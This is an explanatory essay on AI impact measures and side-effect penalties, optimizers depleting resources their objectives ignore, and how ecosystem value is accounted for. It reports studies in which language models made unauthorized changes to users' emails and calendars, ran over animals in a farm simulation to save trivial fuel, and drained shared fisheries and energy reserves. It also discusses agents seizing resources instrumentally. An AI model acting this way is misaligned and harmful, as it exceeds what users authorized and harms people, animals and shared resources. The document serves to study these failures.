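# Impact Measures and the Hidden Value of Resources That Look Idle

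## What are impact measures, and why do some resources look idle?

An impact measure is a rule that assigns a number to how much an action changes the world. AI safety researchers proposed subtracting this number, suitably scaled, from a software agent's score, which gives the agent a reason to leave alone anything its task does not require it to change. This penalty matters most for things the score leaves out. Suppose a planner has to choose where a farm should put its next field, and the farm's records list a wetland as unused land because nothing grows there that anyone sells. The wetland may hold back floods, and the village wells may depend on water that seeps down from it. The records include neither benefit, so draining the wetland appears to do no harm.

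Governments keep records of this kind too. The Department of Land Resources' *Wastelands Atlas of India* (2010) classes "Waterlogged/Marshy" land as wasteland, along with sands, barren rock and salt-affected soil. Marsh was a small part of the total, covering 0.31% of the country in 2003. By the 2015–16 survey, all the categories together covered almost 17% of India, according to Dialogue Earth's *As India maps wasteland environmentalists debate definition*, and critics of the survey objected that marshes are essential for recharging groundwater. The Weekend Leader's *Wastelands in India at around 17% in 2015-16* (2019) lists waterlogged and marshy land among the categories of wasteland that shrank after 2008–09, so draining a marsh can be counted as reducing wasteland.

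A farm planner, whether a person, a ministry or a program, is an optimizer if it picks the actions that score highest on its objective, the quantity it tries to increase. The literature on impact measures deals with programs, and mostly with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which software learns to act by collecting rewards. The agent is the program that makes the choices. A state is a description of the agent's surroundings at one moment (wetland intact, no field yet), and an action is something the agent can do that may lead to another state. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number given by a reward function the designer wrote. The no-op is the action of doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

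The agent tries to maximize more than the next reward. It adds up all future rewards, and multiplies each by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Discounting also shrinks late losses. A flood that comes 500 steps after the wetland is drained counts for less than 0.7% of its size, so an agent may drain the wetland even if its designer included floods in the reward function.

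### The hope of not having to list every harm

A designer could add a penalty for draining the wetland to the reward function, but the agent could still damage things the designer didn't list. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can penalize that, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and it may not be feasible to find and penalize every possible disruption. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment leaves the agent indifferent to the rest, so it may cause a major disruption elsewhere for even a tiny gain on its task.

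A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require. Amodei and colleagues noticed that very different tasks can have similar side effects. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. They therefore proposed addressing side effects in general with an impact regularizer, a penalty on "change to the environment" itself.

They were not the first to propose this penalty. They mention an earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents", and Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) had already described the penalty in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, which is dated 2015 but appeared online in 2017. Armstrong and Levinstein worried about very powerful systems with simple goals, such as making paperclips. The standard remedy was to add safety clauses to the goal (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone, don't reduce anyone's happiness),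 but the list has to grow as the system gains power. They replaced the list with one formula, U = u − μR, where u measures success at the goal, R measures how much the system changes the world, and μ sets the importance of R. They measured that change against a world in which nobody ever switched the system on.

One version of R tracks millions or billions of miscellaneous facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io. The system has to keep the probabilities of all these facts about the same as they would be without it. Nobody has to specify what the things being tracked are useful for, which makes this approach attractive for protecting natural systems, whose uses people often discover late.

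Later proposals changed the parts and kept the shape. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most of them. In slightly simpler notation it reads:

R(sₜ) = r(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

The first term, r(sₜ), is the reward that the designer specified for the state at time t. The baseline bₜ is the comparison state, such as the agent's starting state or the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. The deviation measure d defines how far the actual state is from the baseline. Some deviation measures count the states that have become harder to reach, and others are based on how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals. The penalty weight λ sets how much reward the agent gives up to avoid one unit of impact, and the product λ · d is the impact penalty.

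Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette to explain why a designer might subtract points for irreversible changes instead of forbidding them. An agent that must never do anything irreversible cannot break an egg, even if its owner wants breakfast. Under a penalty, the agent can make the omelette because the reward outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a few seconds by walking through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. However, if the reward for wheat is high enough, the agent drains the wetland despite the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein saw this problem and asked for an upper limit on the task reward u but none on the penalty R, so that no success at the task could outweigh unlimited damage.

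### What a safe measure would have to catch

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, set a standard for the deviation measure. It must capture every change to anything a human might care about, so that no action rated "low impact" can destroy a lot of value. It must also raise few enough false alarms that some plans still count as low impact. These requirements conflict. Counting the particles an action affects would miss nothing, but it would rule out every plan, since even a one-gram weight on Earth pulls on the Moon and every sneeze has some tiny effect on distant galaxies. Yudkowsky still thought a safe measure might exist. "Impact on everything people care about" is complicated, but a much simpler quantity, roughly "impact on everything", might put an upper limit on it. If that works, a designer can protect a wetland's functions without having to identify them.

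In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, first author on the omelette paper, described work on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment", a way to avoid catastrophes without first specifying everything people want. But Krakovna thought that a measure with no information at all about human preferences probably could not be useful. One example in the interview, which comes from Armstrong, is a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but somebody might mind a great deal if it is special in some way, and the size of the splash does not show which it is. A wetland raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a hectare of marsh that feeds the wells may look the same as one that does not in every respect the measure tracks.

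Impact measures assume that the present state of the world is worth keeping. This is easy to defend for a furnished room, since people arranged the furniture, but nobody arranged the atmosphere. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) takes up an argument from earlier work that the air contains the oxygen humans want because humans evolved on Earth. The paper's own proposal draws the line between helpful and harmful performance at the value people would get with no agent deployed. People also adapt to a valley, by digging wells where there is already water. The argument from adaptation is weaker here than for oxygen, because people can only partly adapt to a landscape in a few generations, and they would gladly change some natural states, such as a swamp that breeds malaria. A penalty on change preserves those states too.

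Side effects are a practical problem in current software too. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers gave 201 office tasks to 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models made unauthorized changes to emails, calendars or support tickets in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the models should have asked the user first. On unambiguous tasks, they made unauthorized changes in 4.1% of successful runs. The researchers could detect these changes because they had listed what the user had authorized for each task. Writing such a list is feasible for a calendar but not for a river basin.

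### Three ways for value to stay hidden

An idle-looking resource is one that adds nothing to the decision-maker's objective while unused, though people or ecosystems may depend on it. The planner's wetland is an example. Such a resource's value can be left out of the decision at three points, and it matters a lot which one.

Unweighted value is value that the agent's model includes but its objective leaves out. For example, a farm program might model how a marsh recharges the village wells, but have a reward that depends only on tonnes of wheat. India's marshes seem to be a case of this, at least for a planner who has heard the critics. Such a planner knows that the marshes recharge groundwater, but the label "wasteland" gives this no weight. In such cases, someone who knows the value can in principle add it to the objective, although finding the right number may be hard.

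When a resource's value is undiscovered, the model includes the resource but not what it does. A forest inventory may list the height and density of a shrub whose bark contains a drug that no chemist has isolated. No designer can write a reward term for that drug. A penalty on change might still save the shrub, because the penalty applies if the shrub disappears, regardless of what the shrub is good for. If impact measures can contribute something special to nature protection, it is probably in cases like this one.

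Unmodelled value is the value of a resource that the model leaves out entirely. For example, a program might choose refrigerants by price, toxicity and cooling power, with nothing in its states to represent the ozone layer. Its model represents two futures that differ only in their ozone as the same state, so the deviation between them is zero and raising λ adds no penalty.

The same wetland can fall under any of these headings, depending on who is planning. A hydrologist's model may include the flow of water to the wells, while a land surveyor's model may include only the outline of the marsh. A grain trader's model may include neither the flow nor the outline.

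### A valley with four states

A model with four states is enough to show how the penalty works. In a valley, the wetland is either intact or drained, and a field is either there or not.

| | No field | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Wetland intact | The starting state | The agent has built on dry ground (reward 9) |
| Wetland drained | The agent has drained the wetland, built a field and later cleared it | The agent has drained the wetland and built there (reward 10) |

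The agent has three options at the start. Doing nothing earns 0. Building a field on dry ground earns 9, and the agent can undo this later by clearing the field. Draining the wetland and building there earns 10, perhaps because the soil is richer. The agent can clear that field too, but it can't restore the wetland. It earns a reward only for the first field it builds, and clearing a field earns nothing.

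With no penalty, the agent compares scores of 0, 9 and 10 and picks the 10, which permanently drains the valley's wetland. It would make the same choice if draining scored only a hundredth of a point more than the next best option.

Now add a penalty, and let x and y be the deviations that the measure assigns to building on dry ground and to draining. Let doing nothing have a deviation of zero. The agent prefers dry ground to draining when 9 − λx is greater than 10 − λy, or when λ(y − x) is greater than 1. It prefers dry ground to doing nothing when λx is less than 9. If x is 0.2 and y is 1, every λ between 1.25 and 45 satisfies both conditions, so the designer has plenty of room for error in choosing λ.

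If x is 0.95 and y is still 1, the first condition requires a λ above 20 and the second a λ below about 9.5, so no value works. A designer who starts with a large λ and slowly lowers it will see the agent do nothing until λ drops below 10, and then drain the wetland. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a designer might take a million small steps through the range where the system does nothing, then pass over the safe range into the dangerous one on the next step. In this valley a safe range exists only if x is less than nine tenths of y, so no λ can help unless the measure scores a field on dry ground clearly lower than a drained wetland.

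## Why does an optimizer use up what its objective leaves out?

In the four-state valley, the agent drained the wetland for one extra point of reward. Invented numbers can produce any behavior, so this example doesn't show whether optimizers in general tend to use up whatever their objectives leave out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought they did. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The word "often" leaves open when this happens. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that the claim is not obviously true. An agent that maximizes some variables probably does push the others to unusual values, but an agent that needs only plausible values might not.

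Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which optimizing an incomplete objective is certain to do harm.

### A world with one budget

One model of this problem describes the world with a list of numbers, called attributes, that each measure something people want more of. In a valley, these might be tonnes of crops, hectares of wetland and the number of fish in the river. People's true utility, U, rises whenever any attribute rises. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, rules out physically impossible states. C also rises with every attribute, so all of them draw on one limited budget of land, water and effort. Each attribute has a minimum value.

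The people in this model cannot change the world themselves. They give that job to a robot, along with a proxy objective that covers only some of the things they care about. The robot changes the state bit by bit, always within the constraint, until the proxy reaches its maximum, or forever if it has none. The results hold for any optimization method that drives the proxy this high.

Theorem 1 shows that if a robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor in that state. To prove it, suppose the robot has settled while some wetland remains above the floor. The robot could drain a small amount ε of wetland and use the freed budget to raise crops by a small amount δ. This would increase the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that the robot had settled.

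The proof holds whether the wetland's value is given no weight in the objective, hasn't been discovered, or is missing from the model. As long as the robot finds out how to produce more crops, it will reduce the wetland to its minimum level.

A valley with two attributes, crops c and wetland w, shows what this costs. Let the constraint be c² + w² ≤ 100, so that each extra unit of either one uses more of the budget than the last. True utility is c + w, and neither attribute can fall below zero. The valley starts with 3 units of crops and 8 of wetland, and the robot's proxy is crops alone. If the robot uses up the spare budget before it touches the wetland, it passes through these states:

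| | Crops | Wetland | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Spare budget used up | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Best possible state | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| Later | 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The robot first doubles the crops without reducing the wetland. For a short while after that, each unit of wetland it gives up yields more than one unit of crops, and utility rises slightly to its maximum. Each further unit of wetland then yields less, and growing the tenth unit of crops uses up the last 4.36 units of wetland. Utility stays above its starting value until crops pass 9.94, so an inspector visiting before then would have reported an improvement.

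Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in utility in a model of a recommendation system, with a sum-of-squares constraint on four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility eventually fell below its starting value whichever two of the four they put in the proxy.

An attribute at its minimum is not always a disaster, and the paper acknowledges that the outcome of Theorem 1 "may not even be suboptimal". If the valley had started at (1, 8), worth 9, the robot would still have ended at (10, 0), worth 10, and left people one point better off.

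### When the damage has no limit

Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which a robot that optimizes an incomplete proxy for long enough will bring utility down to any chosen level, however terrible, or below it. The first is that the floor of a neglected attribute is low enough for the chosen level. The second is that, for every level one might choose, the feasible states that are at least that good form a bounded set. This means, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

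The proof is a longer version of the first one. Among the acceptable states, meaning the feasible states at least as good as the chosen level, some state has the highest proxy score. Starting from that state, the robot can trade a little more wetland for crops and reach a higher score than any acceptable state has. A robot that keeps raising its score must therefore leave the acceptable states. Boundedness is also necessary. For a case where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete proxy that a robot can maximize while true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

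Diminishing returns are the usual source of boundedness. In Proposition 1, the utility people get from spending a bit more of the budget on an attribute shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows. The sets are then bounded if utility and cost are also sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the cost of a unit never becomes negligible. Food probably behaves like this, since a tenth harvest matters less to a village than its first.

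The harm then depends largely on how bad it is for the omitted resource to reach its lowest possible level. In the crops-and-wetland valley, the loss stops at one point because the wetland cannot go below zero, and zero is not very bad. Losing all its drinking water would be far worse for a village than losing all its scenery.

The result also fails when there is no trade-off. If the wetland lies on ground too salty to farm, draining it gains the robot nothing. If the wetland supplies the irrigation water, more wetland makes more crops possible, so C no longer rises with w. A robot whose model includes this will look after the wetland as far as the crops need it. A robot that stops early, say at 6 units of crops, also does no harm.

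Other models of a proxy give less uniform results. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus a random error. In this model, Goodhart's law, the idea that optimizing a measure can harm the goal it stands for, is very weak when the errors follow a normal distribution. It can become strong when extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution. So a flawed objective does not guarantee disaster, and the harm depends partly on how large its rare errors can be.

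### Holding the wetland still

Proposition 2 is the most important result for impact measures. Suppose the robot can hold every neglected attribute at its starting value, and the designer sets the proxy equal to true utility with those attributes frozen. The proxy and true utility then agree in every state the robot visits, so raising the proxy also raises true utility. In the valley, the proxy becomes c + 8. The robot raises crops to 6 and stops, because any more would cut into the wetland. The valley ends up worth 14, only 0.14 below the best possible.

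Freezing lowers the achievable total more from some starting points than from others. A valley that started with 9.5 units of wetland would have room for only 3.12 units of crops, for a total of 12.62.

A penalty can have the same effect as a ban. Let the robot maximize c − λ|w − 8|, where λ is the penalty weight. At (6, 8), draining a sliver of wetland yields 1.33 times as much in crops, so any λ above 1.33 keeps the wetland at 8. With a smaller λ, the robot drains until the ratio of wetland to crops equals λ. At λ = 0.5 it stops near (8.9, 4.5), worth about 13.4. At λ = 1 it stops at the best possible state, because people in this valley value wetland and crops equally and λ = 1 gives the two equal weight in the objective. Moderate errors in λ lose little value here.

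But both the ban and the penalty assume that someone has told the robot to watch w. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it is difficult to make a robot avoid affecting "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes", and they expect robust ways of doing so to remain hard to build. Their other remedy is to let people revise the proxy at regular intervals. A robot with the wetland in its model can hold w at 8 without knowing what the wetland is good for, so it could protect benefits nobody has discovered yet, but only if those benefits depend on what it holds fixed. If w measures area, the robot can keep every hectare and still let fertilizer ruin the water. A robot also cannot deliberately hold fixed a quantity that its model does not represent.

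The proposition also assumes that the robot can raise crops without disturbing anything else people care about. In a real valley, every new field takes some water and soil, so a robot that had to leave everything else exactly as it was could not farm.

### Indifferent agents still need resources

The crop robot drains the wetland because its crops and the wetland compete for land. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) extends the concern about losing what an objective leaves out to places that have nothing to do with the agent's task, since the agent may find a use elsewhere for almost anything it can extract from them.

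In the model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and its options there depend on the resources it brings. An action may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the regions' values, which depend only on their final states. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the sum. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that returns everything it borrows and also yields something new. Solar panels are the paper's example, because they eventually return the energy used to make them.

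If a cheap lunch in the region would supply the resources for a plan that does better elsewhere than the agent could do using nothing from the region, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. The proof needs only the facts that the new resources raise the agent's score elsewhere and that an agent indifferent to the region loses nothing by what it does there to get them.

An agent that cares a little about the region can still exploit it. If the region's condition can shift the agent's utility by at most Δu, the agent exploits the region whenever the gain elsewhere is larger than Δu. Similarly, if an impact penalty has a maximum size, the agent accepts the penalty whenever the gain is larger than that maximum.

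Benson-Tilsen and Soares also built a toy universe out of bits. The agent can burn a bit for one unit of energy or use a unit to flip one, and it scores points for 1s in the regions it cares about. As long as there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it is indifferent to. In the regions it cares about, it burns nearly every bit or sets it to 1, so its interest in a region would not help people who lived there and liked it as it was.

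They use the model to answer the suggestion that a powerful AI would ignore Earth because space holds more energy. An agent that can collect energy from both will do so, unless stripping the biosphere uses more resources than it yields. By their figures, a square meter of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the average square meter holds another 100 million joules in biomass.

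This argument needs an agent that finds the best of all feasible strategies, which its proponents admit would make it "more or less omniscient". It also assumes that the agent is outside its environment and can act on each region independently. Independence is the most doubtful assumption for natural systems. Water flows between regions, so an agent that strips an upland forest may flood the fields it was trying to expand. If its model includes that link, sparing some of the forest serves its own objective.

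*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds at least an element of truth in the related claim that agents with very different goals will all seek power. But it argues that the claim may predict little, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give. A similar limit probably applies to resources. The theorem predicts that an indifferent agent will take resources that are useful and easy to get, but someone still has to find out which resources those are for a particular agent.

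### Language models on a farm

Theorems about perfect optimizers don't establish how current systems behave. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine language models each drive a pair of tractors in a simulated corn harvest. Animals wander across the pasture, and the score does not count them. When one blocks the route, the autopilot stops and lists the model's options with the fuel each would take. Driving over the animal takes no extra fuel, swerving around it usually takes 2 units, and leaving the pasture takes considerably more. Hitting a rock takes 10 units and dents the tractor.

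The study covered 7,201 decisions. In the main version, the briefing said that the models' morality would count toward the score, but didn't define what was moral. GPT-5.6 Terra then drove over the animal in 0.4% of encounters and GPT-4o mini in 98.8%, with the other seven models in between. In a version without the moral instruction, the six models with comparable results that reason before they answer all drove over animals in more than 84% of encounters, and three of them, including Terra, did so every time. No model hit more than about 1% of the rocks, so they all understood the controls and the prices.

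In one respect this is worse than the theorems predict. The crop robot had to drain the wetland to grow more, but the tractors had enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without hitting anything, and none ever ran out. Under the moral briefing, Terra killed three animals in 712 encounters and still harvested the most of its own corn. The models that killed gained almost nothing by it, so a stated fuel use of 2 instead of 0 was apparently enough to make them do it.

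All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farmed ones, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points, and every model killed boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models spared farm animals partly because they were the farmer's property, though they note that some of the wild species could be seen as pests. If they are right about property, the models undervalued animals that nobody owned, which is roughly the mistake India's wasteland maps made with land.

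When the researchers told two of the models that their treatment of animals was part of the score, both killed in fewer than 1% of encounters. So the missing weight was easy to add once someone had named what it should apply to. The moral instruction worked less well. It made no significant difference to how much corn the models took from a neighbor's field, perhaps because the game never paused to prompt them about it, just as nothing prompts a planner who is drawing down an aquifer.

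The wording of the game limits what these results can show about real farms. The briefing repeats that driving over anything except a rock is free, and it tells the models not to waste fuel. A model may take this as a rule of the game and follow it. The exact text also mattered a great deal under the moral briefing. When the researchers removed a section of four points about the tractor's controls, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from killing in 38.7% of encounters to about 4%, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 17.8% to about 3%. Deleting only the sentence in that section that contained the word "free" lowered Gemini's rate to 31.1%, a change that could be chance, so the word does not explain the drop by itself. The large gap between the moral and neutral briefings remained with the shorter text, which makes that finding more reliable than the rate for any one model.

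HarvestBench also tests only unweighted value. The models could see every animal on the map and knew what a pig was.

### Fisheries and other shared stocks

The animals on the farm did not count toward the score, but agents also use up resources that matter to their objectives. Agents that share a lake often catch all the fish, even though next month's catch depends on how many remain, because each agent's objective counts only its own catch.

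GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a common test of this. In its standard fishery, five agents share a lake that holds 100 units of fish. Whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to the limit of 100, so together they can take 50 a month indefinitely. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models in the original study sustained the resource, and that most failures came from poor reasoning about the long-term effects of extraction.

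Poor reasoning is only part of the explanation. *Kant-Q* (2026) replaced the language models with simple reinforcement learners in a copy of the same fishery. Five agents that learned independently emptied the lake in the first month and got 20 fish each. Agents that learned on the assumption that everyone acts alike took 10 a month each and had 120 after a year. Impatience does not explain the difference, because at the discount factor used, 0.9, 10 fish a month forever is worth 100 fish now, five times what the independent learners got. But a single agent cannot secure that monthly catch by holding back, because the others can take the fish it leaves.

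Scarcity also affects whether agents use up a resource they were not told to preserve. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) let four copies of a model share an energy reserve that refills fastest when it is half full. They told each copy to keep its own electricity running and warned that heavy use could reduce later capacity for everyone, but did not tell it to preserve the reserve. When the reserve could refill as fast as the agents needed, all three model families kept it at or very near the half-full level. When demand was 20% above the fastest refill rate, the agents effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. This fits the role of the trade-off in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, since the agents conserved the reserve only when they could do so without giving up electricity they needed.

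The collapse was avoidable, since Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed a plan that kept the reserve healthy under the same conditions. They also calculated that purely self-interested agents would preserve the reserve with a discount factor of 0.95 per round but drain it at 0.90. The language models' results looked more like the 0.90 case. The models spent the first half of the run protecting their supply, and at least 93% of the backup energy they had to buy came in the second half. More reasoning effort helped Gemini a lot but did not help GPT or Grok. The experiment can't show whether the models were short-sighted, misunderstood how the reserve refills or failed to coordinate.

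Larger groups seem to do worse. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for harvesting a common resource, under either selfish or public-spirited instructions. They then simulated users who copied whichever setups earned more. Groups of 4 settled 91% of the way from the worst possible total to the best, and groups of 64 settled at 15%. The game allows only two levels of harvesting, so the exact figures mean little outside it, but selfish strategies probably spread more easily in larger groups, where one agent's restraint is a smaller part of the whole.

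The result can also depend on how the task describes the resource. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), GPT-4o-mini failed to sustain the fishery but succeeded when the shared resource was harmful trash that the agents had to remove.

Agents can also try to govern themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents write laws for their fishery as short programs, vote on them and live under the results. Each agent needed 7 fish a month, so the five needed 35 from a lake that could supply 50. The group got through all 12 months without starvation in only 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% of runs with them, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake's capacity shrank until it could supply only 28 fish a month, these rates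 fell to 0% and 2.5%. A reserve of 100 units in a common treasury raised the rate with laws to 27.5%, mostly because the agents passed laws to share out the reserve.

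## How is the value of unpriced natural systems discovered and counted?

The crop robot preserved the wetland only after someone told it to monitor the wetland. Economists and statisticians have spent decades working out what to monitor in real landscapes and how to value it. They can't rely on market prices alone, because much of what a marsh does has no price.

Suppose a farmer owns a marsh that filters water for a town downstream. If the farmer drains it, each hectare will earn 200 a year from wheat, but the town will have to spend an extra 300 on water treatment. Together they end up 100 worse off, yet the farmer gains the full 200 because the town has never paid for the filtering. The farmer can't easily start charging for it, since the filtered water reaches the town whether or not anyone pays.

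The same gap appears in national accounts. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up what an economy produces, mostly at market prices. Statisticians record the cost of digging the drains as investment and the wheat as output. The marsh's filtering never had a price, so losing it subtracts nothing from GDP. If the town then builds a treatment plant, the construction raises GDP again. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook, treats the depletion of natural resources such as oil as a cost of production. That lowers net domestic product when a country runs down its oil fields, but net domestic product still leaves out the marsh's filtering.

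Natural water filtering can get a price when a city has to consider replacing it. In the 1990s, New York had to choose between building a filtration plant and protecting the upstate hills its water comes from. *Economic returns from the biosphere* (Chichilnisky and Heal, 1998) put the cost of the plant at $6–8 billion and the cost of protection at $1–1.5 billion. The philosopher Mark Sagoff later disputed how much of the saving came from natural filtering. Even so, the city had a cost estimate for the alternative, which a planner looking at an unused marsh usually lacks.

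### Four kinds of value

Economists usually divide the value of a natural system into four kinds. Direct use value comes from using the system itself, as when villagers cut reeds for thatch. Indirect use value comes from what the system does for something else that people use. For example, a belt of mangroves weakens storm waves before they reach the houses behind it.

Option value is what people would pay to keep a possible future use open. A plant breeder might pay to preserve a wild relative of wheat in case a new disease attacks the crop. Quasi-option value is different: it is the extra value of postponing an irreversible choice when the chooser will know more later. Existence value is what people would pay for something to exist even if they never expect to use it. For example, someone in Ohio might give money to protect blue whales without planning to see one.

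Only direct use regularly leaves a record of payment, so it is the kind of value most likely to be included in a planner's objective. Economists mostly have to measure existence value by asking people about it, because it leaves so little trace in behavior. After the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992) asked a national sample of US households what they would pay to prevent another such spill. The answers implied a total of about $2.8 billion, mostly from people who would never visit that coast.

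When surveys ask people what they would pay to protect nature, the answers can depend surprisingly little on how much would be protected. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in work that Exxon funded, asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If respondents were expressing general concern for birds, their answers may show that birds matter to them but don't give a usable price per bird.

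### From a map to a price

The UN's standard for ecosystem accounting, the System of Environmental-Economic Accounting – Ecosystem Accounting (SEEA EA), mostly avoids survey answers of this kind. The UN Statistical Commission adopted it in 2021. A statistician starts with a map and assigns monetary values only in the last two steps. The table below applies the accounts to an invented marsh. Its last column gives the number of countries that compiled each account between 2021 and 2025, according to *Results of the 2025 Global Assessment of Environmental-Economic Accounting and Supporting Statistics* (2026), a survey by UNCEEA, the UN committee that oversees the system.

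| Account | Entry for the marsh | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | 100 hectares in January, 90 in December | 47 |
| Condition | Water level scores 0.6 out of 1 | 33 |
| Services, physical | 45,000 cubic meters of water filtered a year | 34 |
| Services, in money | 18,000 a year | 18 |
| Assets, in money | 450,000 | 10 |

The extent account divides a territory into ecosystem types and records how much of each there was at the start and end of a period. It can show that a marsh has become a wheat field, a change that may not show on a map that labels the marsh "wasteland".

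The condition account records the state of the natural systems that remain. Statisticians choose variables, such as water level or the number of native species, and rescale each from 0 at a low level to 1 at a reference level that represents good condition. Suppose the water table in a healthy marsh lies 10 centimeters below the surface, and the marsh stops functioning as a marsh when the water table falls to 60 centimeters. At 30 centimeters, the score is (60 − 30) / (60 − 10), or 0.6. The choice of reference level can change the score a great deal.

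The next account measures ecosystem services, the benefits people get from the marsh, in physical units. It also records who uses each service and leaves out any service with no user. If nobody lives downstream, the accounts record no filtered water from the marsh, even if a town will need it in twenty years.

The statistician prices the service by estimating what it would sell for if a market existed. One method is to use the price of the cheapest substitute that people would pay for. If a treatment plant cleans water for 0.40 per cubic meter, the marsh's 45,000 cubic meters are worth 18,000 a year. For the asset account, the statistician then adds up the value of the expected future services, discounting the later ones. At a discount rate of 4% a year, a permanent flow of 18,000 a year is worth 18,000 / 0.04, or 450,000.

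### What the accounts leave out

A price of 0.40 reflects the value of the last cubic meter. The townspeople might pay a hundred times that rate for their first few liters a day. Economists call the difference between what buyers would pay and what they do pay consumer surplus. The SEEA EA money accounts exclude this surplus so that their totals are comparable with GDP, which also excludes it. The accounts exclude existence value as well. The standard's list of ecosystem types covers land, fresh water, the sea and places underground, but not the ozone layer.

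Statisticians are less sure of the monetary accounts than of the physical ones. The Statistical Commission asked for a clear statement that the standard's chapters differ in status, and for prompt resolution of the open questions of method in chapters 8 to 11, which deal with valuation (United Nations, 2022). Onder and Van Rompaey (2024) list similar difficulties with the World Bank's accounts of national wealth, including which ecosystems to count as assets and how to avoid counting the same benefit twice. Data are often scarce in developing countries, so the Bank's researchers have to fill the gaps with indirect estimates.

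The number of countries compiling ecosystem accounts, or related accounts on themes such as forests, is growing from a low base. The UN Statistics Division counted 41 in 2023, a later United Nations count found 53 in 2024, and UNCEEA found 58 in 2025. These figures somewhat overstate adoption, since a country qualifies with a single account in five years. Ninety-eight countries compile some part of the wider environmental accounting system, but the most common part is energy accounts, which a planner can't use to learn what a marsh does.

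### A price for the whole planet

Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues (1997) tried to value all the world's ecosystems in *The value of the world's ecosystem services and natural capital*. They divided the planet into 16 types of environment and listed 17 services, such as pollination and flood control. They took estimates of each service's value per hectare per year from more than 100 earlier studies, multiplied them by the area of each environment, and added up the results.

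The team multiplied $14,785 per hectare of wetland by 330 million hectares to get about $4.9 trillion a year. Their estimate for the whole planet was $16 trillion to $54 trillion a year, with an average of $33 trillion. The world's gross national product was then about $18 trillion. Deserts and tundra added nothing to the total because the team had found no usable estimates for them, so missing data had the same effect as a value of zero.

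The team repeated the exercise in *Changes in the global value of ecosystem services* (2014), using newer studies, and got $125 trillion for 2011, compared with about $46 trillion in the original 1997 estimate (both in 2007 dollars). Most of the increase came from new research. The estimated value of a hectare of tidal marsh or mangrove, for example, rose from about $14,000 a year to about $194,000, largely because new studies had measured benefits such as storm protection and waste treatment. An optimizer using the 1997 figure would have valued the marsh at about a fourteenth of the later estimate.

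The 2014 paper also estimated how much the world had lost since 1997 as people converted land to other uses. The loss was $4.3 trillion a year at the old values per hectare and $20.2 trillion at the new ones. The changes in area were the same in both calculations, so the whole difference comes from the values per hectare.

In *Why not to calculate the value of the world's ecosystem services and natural capital* (1998), the economist Michael Toman objected to the 1997 total, calling it "a serious underestimate of infinity". The underlying studies mostly measured what people would pay to avoid small losses. Scaling those prices up to the whole planet can't show what losing all its ecosystems would cost, because people could not live without them.

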